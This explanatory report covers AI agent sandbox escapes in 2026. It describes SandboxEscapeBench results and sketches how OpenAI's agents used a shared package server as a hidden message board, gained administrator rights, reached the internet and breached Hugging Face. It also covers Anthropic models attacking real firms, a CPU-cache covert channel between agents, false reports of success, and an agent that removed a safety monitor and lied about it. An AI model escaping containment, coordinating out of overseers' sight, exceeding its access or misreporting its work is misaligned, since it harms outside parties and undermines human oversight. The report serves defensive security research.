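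A count of flaws also doesn't give a rate of escape, which would require the number of successful escapes and the number of attempts, or at least the time that sandboxes spent exposed to capable attackers. Most of the cases in the table are demonstrations under favourable conditions. The VMware flaws are the only ones that a vendor disclosed as already under attack, but attacks on the others could have gone unnoticed. Some flaws affect only certain configurations. Guests can't use Zapscape against a host that never offers them nested virtualization, but a host that offers it to every customer may have thousands of guests able to try the attack.

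## Controlled tests of AI agents against sandboxes

In controlled tests, researchers put an agent in a sandbox, tell it to get out and record how often it succeeds. These tests count failed attempts, which the public record of flaws leaves out. They are still rare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only six papers on whether agents can break out of or subvert their boundaries, and some of those measure something else, such as whether an agent will run code known to be risky.

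### How SandboxEscapeBench works

SandboxEscapeBench is the most detailed of these tests. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built it to measure escapes from containers and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, needed a way to let agents succeed without endangering a real machine, so they put the container inside a virtual machine:

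1. The test software starts a virtual machine and stores a secret string, called the flag, in one of its files.
2. It starts a container inside the virtual machine, with a deliberate weakness in the container's settings or in the software around it.
3. The agent's harness runs outside the virtual machine and passes the agent's commands into the container.
4. The agent submits the flag. Only an exact match counts as an escape.

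The container runs inside a virtual machine, which acts as its host. An agent that escapes the container can read files on the virtual machine, but the virtual machine still separates the agent from the computer running the test.

The agent has a shell, root rights inside most of the containers, and a network connection, but no search tool. Its instructions describe it as an authorised security tester and tell it to escape, without naming the weakness. Nobody monitors the container, so the agent has no need to hide what it does. The exact match matters because some models falsely report success, as DeepSeek-R1 did in 87 percent of its failed attempts.

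The 18 public scenarios all use documented types of weakness. AISI keeps a further set private.

| Layer | Scenarios | Kinds of weakness | Difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | Excessive permissions in Kubernetes, exposed services and known flaws in related tools | 2, 4, 4, 5 |
| Runtime | 8 | Unsafe container settings, excessive privileges and known flaws in the container launcher | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
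| Kernel | 6 | Weak separation of processes and known flaws in Linux | 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 |

Each scenario's level reflects how long an experienced security professional would need, from less than ten minutes (level 1) to one to two hours (level 5). One expert set the levels and two others rated the scenarios independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

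### Success by layer and difficulty

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts per scenario and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They later added newer models with a limit of 100 million. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the 2.5 million limit, and the other four models had the 100 million limit. The layer columns combine the published results for individual scenarios.

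| Model | Orchestration | Runtime | Kernel | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 | 74 | 33 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29 | 76 | 37 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 90 | 57 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | 78 | 70 | 93 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 25 | 92 | 67 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
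| Claude Mythos Preview | 65 | 93 | 87 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

The strongest models almost never failed at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve configuration mistakes that also occur in real developer tools. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18 percent of its attempts and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16 percent.

Level 4 was harder for the models than level 5, so the human difficulty scale is a poor guide to difficulty for agents. Both level 4 scenarios are in the orchestration layer, which largely explains that layer's low success rates. The layer has only four scenarios, too few to show that Kubernetes is a stronger barrier than the kernel.

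Marchand and colleagues say that Mythos Preview "saturates" the benchmark, because it solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It still failed in 14 of its 90 attempts. In one scenario it succeeded only once. If each new attempt at that scenario had a 20 percent chance, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in five would be:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A repeat of the whole test could therefore easily fall short of a perfect record. In practice, the single-attempt rate applies only when an operator shuts down a sandbox after the first failed attack instead of letting agents keep trying.

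Five attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about any one scenario. When all *n* attempts succeed, the lower end of the 95 percent interval that Marchand and colleagues use is:

n ÷ (n + 1.96²)

For five successes out of five, the lower end of the confidence interval is 57 percent. For no successes out of five, the upper end is 43 percent, so failing all five attempts at a scenario is weak evidence that a model can't do it.

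### Budgets, hints and broken sandboxes

In the original tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Across all the scenarios combined, each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. But agents may never succeed in exploiting a particular weakness until the budget is large enough, so a failed test with a small budget doesn't rule out an escape. Trying again is also cheap, since many attempts cost only about a dollar each.

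The newer models had a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original 2.5 million, which complicates comparisons in the table. If each tenfold increase added 10 points, a figure chosen for illustration, the larger budget would add 16 points, more than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Marchand and colleagues also plot success at smaller budgets, which allows a fairer comparison.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were rerun with a hint that named the problem, to separate finding a weakness from exploiting it. Below 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both models a great deal, which suggests that they spend much of their early effort searching for the weakness. With more tokens, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks, but GPT-5 did about as well without it.

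With the larger budget, the newer models' success rates followed the logarithmic trend on easy scenarios until they reached 100 percent, but levelled off on harder ones. This may not reflect a limit on their ability, because the agents often broke the sandbox while attacking it and could then do nothing more. That happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 47 to 65 percent of the failures of each of the other three newer models in the table. Marchand and colleagues count these attempts as failures because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. In 18 cases the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel, though the outer layer still kept those agents away from the computer running the test.

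Models can also score low because they refuse to continue. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 percent of attempts, well below the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92 percent of its failures and often asked for proof of authorisation. An attacker who persuaded it to continue might succeed more often.

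### What the rates leave out

The chance that an agent escapes in ordinary use has three parts:

P(escape) = P(agent tries) × P(usable flaw is present) × P(agent exploits it)

The probability that an agent escapes in a given session is the probability that it tries, times the probability that the host has a usable flaw if it tries, times the probability that it succeeds if both are true. SandboxEscapeBench sets the first two to 1 by telling the agent to escape and supplying the flaw, so its results estimate only the probability of success. If an agent tried in one session out of 100 and one host in 50 had a usable flaw, a model with an 84 percent success rate would escape about once in 6,000 sessions. The rates for attempts and flaws in this example are invented, and a benchmark can't supply the real ones. The real rate of attempts isn't zero, because agents have left sandboxes outside such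 tests, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The second value also depends on the agent. The public benchmark included only documented flaws, but an agent that can discover new flaws may find one it can use on a fully updated host. Monitoring, however, could stop an attack that succeeds in the unmonitored test.

The benchmark also does not test its own outer layer. Marchand and colleagues say that the virtual machine has no known vulnerabilities, and they leave attacks on hypervisors and hardware side channels out of scope. But during development, models found four unintended routes to the flag. Two used default login details that the virtual machine's management software includes to make new machines easy to set up, so the researchers disabled password logins and replaced the default keys. The other two used a kernel flaw other than the intended one, and the researchers closed them by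 removing a kernel feature and a container privilege.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) states the general rule that a test environment must be more secure than its target, because an agent may otherwise find the environment easier to attack. SandboxEscapeBench can run its virtual machines on QEMU and KVM, so its safety partly depends on software in which agents have since found serious flaws.

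A test that checks only for a stolen file can also miss information leaking between sandboxes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes agents in separate microVMs that exchanged secrets through shared hardware when asked to.

Results from these tests go out of date quickly. In March 2026, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that no model had solved the hardest scenarios. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved all of them. Marchand and colleagues compare this progress with Cybench, an earlier test of hacking skills, on which the best scores took about 18 months to rise from 10 to 82 percent. They now advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default, and cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends a hypervisor as the minimum,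 with a restricted container inside it.

### A vendor's rerun

Edera sells isolation software that gives each workload its own kernel in a small virtual machine, using a hypervisor based on Xen. Edera reports in its *Container Escape Benchmark* that it ran 14 of the 18 scenarios on a live cluster and assessed the other four on paper because they needed a kernel version or component that its product doesn't use. By its count, the product blocked 16 scenarios and mitigated one. The remaining one succeeded because the operator had given the sandbox access to the host's files. Edera's remedy is to forbid that access.

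The rerun supports only the conclusion that a separate kernel defeats many attacks designed for containers. Edera also claims that the expected escape rate for AI agents falls from about 50 percent to zero, but it describes trying the escape techniques directly and mentions no agent in this part of the work. The scenarios also weren't designed to attack a hypervisor, so blocking them is weak evidence that Edera's own boundary has no flaws.

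A second experiment came closer to testing that boundary. Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 root access in a sandbox and documentation for Edera's product, then told it to reach the host. The model tried for several days and failed. This is useful evidence, but Edera sells the product and the experiment involved only one model, which was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview on the original benchmark.

### Virtual machines under attack

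In August 2026, Trail of Bits recommended a specialised virtual machine monitor with a small attack surface, such as Firecracker, after its test agent had escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine. The same agent crashed the host from inside Firecracker but didn't escape, though Trail of Bits thinks it might have with more time.

Its other advice applies to any monitor. Operators should turn off features the agent doesn't need, since even a virtual display adds code that an attacker can target. They should restrict network access and passwords, watch what the agent does, limit how long it can run and give it a clean environment each time.

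Trail of Bits also wants operators to use software distributions that deliver fixes quickly, because an older distribution may wait a long time to adopt a fix that the original developers have already published. The benefit is easy to estimate:

average number of known, unpatched flaws = flaws disclosed per day × days until the fix is installed

As an illustration, a host with 12 relevant flaws a year and a 30-day patching delay would have about one unpatched flaw at any given time. With a three-day delay, it would have one about a tenth of the time. Faster patching doesn't protect against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

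Operators who need GPUs or Windows, as Guan and colleagues did, may have to keep a general-purpose monitor instead of a smaller one and rely more on the other measures.

### Replace the boundary or fix the flaws

Trail of Bits concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine no longer contains an agent with advanced hacking skills, and Schneier (2026) agrees in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) propose pairing the agent's virtual machine with a second one that handles all its network and storage requests, so the host no longer has to process them. Hardware protection isolates both machines. The proposal still uses virtual machines, so the objection is to the large amount of host software that agents can reach through ordinary ones.

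The opposing view is that the test exposed particular flaws, not a failure of virtualization itself, and that developers should fix them and can use the same kind of agent to find others before attackers do. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which proposes a safer way to grade coding agents, treats containers and virtual machines as trustworthy on the assumption that programs such as OpenAI's Patch the Planet will get newly found bugs fixed. The paper offers no evidence that the fixes will arrive in time.

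The two sides differ mainly over whether developers can remove flaws faster than agents find them. There is reason for doubt, since QEMU's developers say that much of its older code wasn't written with malicious guests in mind and that the project lacks the resources to audit and defend all of it. They therefore promise security only for certain uses, including running virtual machines with KVM. Removing old code could help. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, as saying that one feature involved in the Trail of Bits test was needed only for Windows XP and 2003 and should be retired.

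Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* points out that Firecracker still depends on the host's Linux kernel. Edera has a product to sell and discloses that Trail of Bits has audited it, but an escape in October 2026 confirmed this part of its argument. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the security researcher Paulos Yibelo, whose team had help from an AI model, used a flaw in the host kernel's network code to take over a host from inside a Firecracker microVM.

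The flaw involved a feature that lets Linux postpone calculating a packet's checksum, which usually saves processor time. Yibelo ran Firecracker as root without the jailer that normally confines it, and AWS said its own services weren't affected.

This case supports both sides. A specialised monitor that had worked in August was not enough by itself two months later, but an ordinary kernel patch fixed the problem. The first point should matter more to an operator running a capable agent today, because the agent can attack before the patch arrives. SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing their patches at the end of October.

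## Incidents at AI laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and data. Unlike the agents in SandboxEscapeBench, they had not been told to escape. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that dates most of the steps, so readers can trace the agents' path from one boundary to the next.

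The account is mostly OpenAI's own. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check the key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed how the models behaved. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), James Mickens, one of Guillotine's designers, found the first public disclosures plausible but said outsiders couldn't tell whether anything was missing.

### The sandbox and OpenAI's reasons for it

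OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python and a package installer. In the evaluations behind the incident, the container ran inside a parent virtual machine. Separate network controls limited which outside addresses the agent could contact.

The containers couldn't download software from public package sites. They got it from JFrog's package server Artifactory, which OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credentials. Some could also view web pages through a service called WebCache, which applied central rules to their requests.

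| Part of the environment | OpenAI's stated reason | Part in the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Network controls separate from the container | Give the agent a usable computer but control its connections | Blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July |
| Internal package server | Allow necessary installations, reduce direct outside access and improve reliability | The agents' main route to the internet |
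| Shared login for that server | Let agents fetch packages | Let agents leave messages for one another, and later helped them gain administrator rights |
| WebCache | Allow browsing under central control | Gave agents a route to outside sites in May |
| Production safeguards switched off | Measure the models' full abilities | Classifiers that could have flagged the activity weren't running |

OpenAI cites usefulness and reliability, not speed, as its reasons for these choices. The package server was also partly a security measure, because it kept containers away from public sites. On this evidence, the incident isn't a case of a performance shortcut cancelling isolation, but it has the same structure, because a path the designers opened on purpose led around the isolation layers.

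OpenAI also doesn't explain why it hadn't required microVMs for every workload. Memory use and the need for nested virtualization discouraged other operators, but whether they also discouraged OpenAI is unknown.

### A package server becomes a message board

The trouble began with tasks that agents couldn't complete. On 8 May, an agent in training needed files from Google Drive, which its sandbox couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get them through Artifactory, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note on Artifactory asking for a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

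The shared login let agents write to the server, so this message board didn't depend on any software flaw. In Lampson's terms, it was a storage channel. The agents could have communicated even if their containers had been perfectly isolated from each other, because they could all reach the same server.

By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. At about that time, an internal team noticed messages on the board and forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents used another flaw in the server to turn the shared login into administrator rights. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that it didn't need to stop.

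After the agents' traffic made the server unavailable on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. An agent reached an outside website less than 47 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July. Agents also started a new message board that day, this time using folder names.

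A message board matters because it lets agents combine partial discoveries. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making any one of them. If 1,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one makes all three is:

1 − (1 − 0.01³)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

If they share what they find, each discovery needs only one agent to make it:

(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.9999

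The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that discoveries are independent and easy to pass on. But it shows how an attack that is almost impossible for separate agents can become almost certain to succeed when they share a service.

The tasks affected how often agents looked for a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. No model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Fewer agents might have tested the boundaries if the impossible tasks had been fixed or removed, although this would not have made the boundaries stronger.

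### 9 July: the virtual machine and the network controls

On 9 July an agent working on ExploitGym escaped its container and gained root access to the virtual machine around it. A second agent did the same that night. OpenAI doesn't say which flaw or setting allowed this.

The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but the outbound network controls blocked the connection. Root access inside the virtual machine evidently wasn't enough to switch those controls off. This suggests OpenAI enforced them from outside the machine, as Guan and colleagues did with the firewall in their worm experiment.

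The agent reached the internet through an Artifactory server. The network controls let sandboxes contact this server, which could contact the internet, and a flaw in the server let the agent use that internet connection. The controls blocked direct internet access but not access through an approved service.

Agents didn't need to take over the virtual machine to reach the internet. Other agents had reached it through Artifactory in May, and again the day before the first agent took over a virtual machine. Even a perfect virtual machine, which kept the agents off the host computer, could have left this route open.

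Several agents then guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their evaluation tasks. Between 10 and 13 July, they found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and used them, along with flaws in the platform's systems, to expand their access. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers, gained root on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code in a Hugging Face container, they had administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

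Some agents also used Artifactory to attack other sandboxes at OpenAI. The server kept copies of container images, and an agent replaced a trusted image with one it controlled. Any evaluation that fetched the image could then have run the agent's code. OpenAI found no sign that another workload ran it, but the attempt shows that a shared server can give an agent a route into other sandboxes as well as to the internet.

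### 19 July: from a container to the cluster

The kernel escape of 19 July started in a container running Artifactory, not in one of the agents' own sandboxes. The container shared a Linux kernel with its worker machine, and that kernel still had a publicly known flaw, CVE-2026-53362. Agents adapted existing exploit code and gained root on the worker. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

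Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) traces the flaw to a missing size check in the code that splits network packets. An ordinary user in a container who had permission to create a network namespace could exploit it to take over the host, even with SELinux, an extra set of access rules in the kernel, turned on. Red Hat's current system grants this permission by default, partly so that people can run containers and application sandboxes without administrator rights. Turning it off was a temporary remedy that would break some of those sandboxes. The lasting remedy was to install a kernel that includes the size check.

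Red Hat announced the flaw on 1 July, released its first fix the next day, and had fixes for all its affected products by 14 July. OSV's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) dates the public record to 4 July and gives the flaw a severity of 7.8 out of 10. OpenAI doesn't say which version of Linux its worker ran, so these dates don't show exactly when it could have installed a fix. A University of Wisconsin–Madison notice lists corrected versions of the standard kernel and warns that exploit code was public, though the university knew of no attacks at the time. According to Corgea (2026), a security vendor, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August.

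The agents moved from the worker through the connected environment and became administrators of the cluster. They also obtained tokens for OpenAI's cloud services and opened public network entrances that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.

The kernel flaw may not explain all of this. In OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store at 14:43, more than an hour before the kernel escape at 15:59. They either stole those secrets by another route or had already escaped somewhere else.

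On the same day, agents running a different model found material from an earlier attack in a publicly readable part of Artifactory's cache. It included the server's signing key for administrator credentials, a key that earlier agents had stolen on 13 July. The new agents used it to issue themselves administrator credentials. Reusing a sandbox after an incomplete cleanup poses a similar danger, but here the leftover material passed between separate evaluations through a shared server.

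### A lower layer or a way around it

Fixing the kernel would have prevented the escape of 19 July but left the route to Hugging Face open. Removing Artifactory would have closed that route, but a container without it would still have shared a kernel with its host. An operator who treats both events simply as sandbox escapes could spend heavily on fixing one problem and leave the other in place.

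Artifactory ran in its own container, and once agents could run code in the server, they could attack that container's boundary. Putting every agent in a microVM doesn't strengthen the container around a service the agent can reach. A microVM that can contact such a service depends on the service's software, its credentials and the machine it runs on, so all of these belong to the trusted computing base.

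### Repairs in July and August

OpenAI began containing the incident on 19 and 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym, required every workload in the research container service to run in a microVM, and at first denied all outbound network access. It blocked access to Artifactory, then removed the server from the container service. It cut the private connections to WebCache and stopped workloads from creating public entrances to the network. By 25 July it had stopped training and running the research model that had led the attack.

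The microVM rule addressed the weak boundary beneath the containers. Removing Artifactory addressed the sideways path, and denying outbound access guarded against similar paths through other services. These measures were much broader than those of 5 and 6 July, which had closed only particular routes through a server that stayed in place.

OpenAI's longer-term plan has three parts for what it calls confined execution:

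- High-risk or untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- These workloads get two separate layers of network isolation, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster.
- OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace the services they can still reach.

As written, the plan covers only high-risk workloads, while the emergency rule covered every workload in the service. Its scope therefore depends on how OpenAI decides which workloads are high-risk. The May incidents began in ordinary training tasks about a spreadsheet and a protein database, which few people would have considered high-risk.

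The network part of the plan bars high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached web service that some of them need. It is also meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary, as agents did on 19 July.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says that meeting the new standards caused significant costs and delays to research. In mid-August, OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of workloads to upgraded environments. Expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for the microVMs, which provide the stronger isolation layer.

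### Paths left open by mistake

At Anthropic, agents reached real companies' systems without breaking through any isolation layer. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, grouped into three incidents, in which a model gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

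The models were trying to find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. Yan and colleagues had found the same kind of error in Amazon's sandboxes.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target's. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that stayed on a public software site for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

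Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't an escape rate, because no working barrier separated these agents from the internet. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the other runs had the same open connection. The figure also leaves out agents that used the internet without breaking into anything.

Anthropic stresses that Claude used an open path, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw. It calls its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for how Claude reached the internet, but less fair for what Opus 4.7 did after it recognised that a system was real.

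A connection test before each evaluation could have helped, but a smaller hypervisor wouldn't have. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and check outside partners more strictly.

OpenAI had an incident of this kind on 20 September, after its July repairs. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside company's chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. Tracekit Box avoids such paths by keeping name lookups out of the sandbox.

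This time OpenAI noticed the connection quickly. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Anthropic's open connections had gone unnoticed for months. Monitoring can't undo what an agent does before the alert, and 15 minutes would be enough to send out a password.

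### Training without the live internet

OpenAI paused its most advanced training after the September incident. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out early guidelines for continuing such training. A safety case, as used in industries such as aviation, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI describes safety cases of that standard as a goal it has not yet reached.

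The guidelines instruct developers to test containment by using models from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, research systems and outer network boundary. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* also quotes an instruction to test every service the model could reach, including an internet cache. That instruction is the most direct lesson from Artifactory. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to a model's later use inside or outside the company.

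OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for models in training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents can browse a stored, indexed copy of web material but can't contact live sites. OpenAI says training and most evaluations don't need the live internet.

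Before July, OpenAI justified WebCache by saying that some workloads needed browsing. The offline copy suggests that OpenAI could have met much of that need without a live connection, though the overhead may have been high. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* relays a warning from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that cutting AI data centres off from outside networks would involve heavy overhead, but he gives no figure there.

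OpenAI also used large numbers of agents to test its new defences. Some escaped from the hardened virtual machines, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. The environment was still connected to a few services for metrics, logging and authentication. In almost all of these, the agents found vulnerabilities that gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI patched the services and tightened the network rules.

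These tests also produced the hidden channel between agents in separate microVMs, which ran through a processor cache. OpenAI added checks to its monitoring in response. The checks may catch agents that discuss their plans or behave oddly, but they don't close the channel. Doing so would probably require sharing less hardware, which would cost more.

By November, training had no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes with limited privileges inside virtual machines, and network boundaries that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It concludes from the Hugging Face incident that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone" for highly capable models.

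### Three explanations

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. He favours a public scale that scores each layer's strength from 0, for no enforcement, to 4. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but plenty of evidence supports his view. OpenAI used one login for many workloads, left a known kernel flaw in place and continued the evaluation after an alert. Anthropic and its partner didn't check that their sandboxes were offline.

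In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also criticizes OpenAI's security work, faulting the company for rebuilding Artifactory in early July without patching a "weeks-old" kernel flaw. Green is right that the patch was missing but slightly wrong about the timing, because Red Hat had announced the flaw only five days before the rebuilt server came online. The flaw was 18 days old when the agents used it, so most of the delay in patching came after the rebuild.

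Better construction wouldn't have removed every flaw. Agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory, which even a careful operator can't patch in advance. Kernel-enforced barriers such as namespaces score 3 out of 4 on the scale that TechRadar's author praises, but CVE-2026-53362 defeated barriers of that kind. Scoring a sandbox layer by layer could also miss a shared server that lets an agent bypass several layers at once.

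Schneier and Trail of Bits see a limit of sandboxing itself when it relies on ordinary virtual machines. OpenAI's October tests support a broader version of this view, because agents found flaws in virtual machines and supporting services that the company had already tried to harden.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, which changed what the recipients did. He compares this to a worm that spreads through email, Slack or shared documents instead of the cache. A personal agent has to read such messages to be useful, so stronger isolation from the host wouldn't solve the problem.

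That argument is strongest for deployed agents. In training, OpenAI could replace the live web with a stored copy and remove the package server, but a customer who wants an agent to answer email has to give it access to email. The operator then has to rely more on the model's behaviour, permissions and monitoring. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the tendency fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and harness OpenAI uses in its products. This is a large effect, but OpenAI measured it on its own models with a test it designed after the incident.

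Monitoring has weaknesses too. OpenAI replayed the July activity through its newer monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what those agents had done when it built the system, so the replay can't show how well the system would detect a new kind of attack. The Vanguard USA also reports a later case in which an agent using GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and lied about it.

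Mickens instead told the Harvard Gazette that researchers should respond to the limits of present sandboxes by building stronger ones, and he cited his group's work on new hardware and software. He is defending his own research, but Guillotine's separate hardware is meant to reduce problems such as the cache channel that OpenAI found.

In its explanation, OpenAI puts more weight on independence between controls, so that defeating one doesn't help an attacker defeat the next. This explanation fits the details of the July incident best. Artifactory supplied packages, held container images for other evaluations, carried messages between agents and could reach the internet, so taking over that one server weakened several boundaries at once. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the security monitoring tool, so the system meant to detect the attack wasn't fully separate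 from the systems under attack.

The independence of controls explains less about Anthropic's incidents, where the network barrier was missing, though a second network control managed by someone else might have caught the mistake. Operators would also have to keep testing that controls are still separate, because OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap. A DNS misconfiguration at OpenAI let a model out two months after the July repairs.
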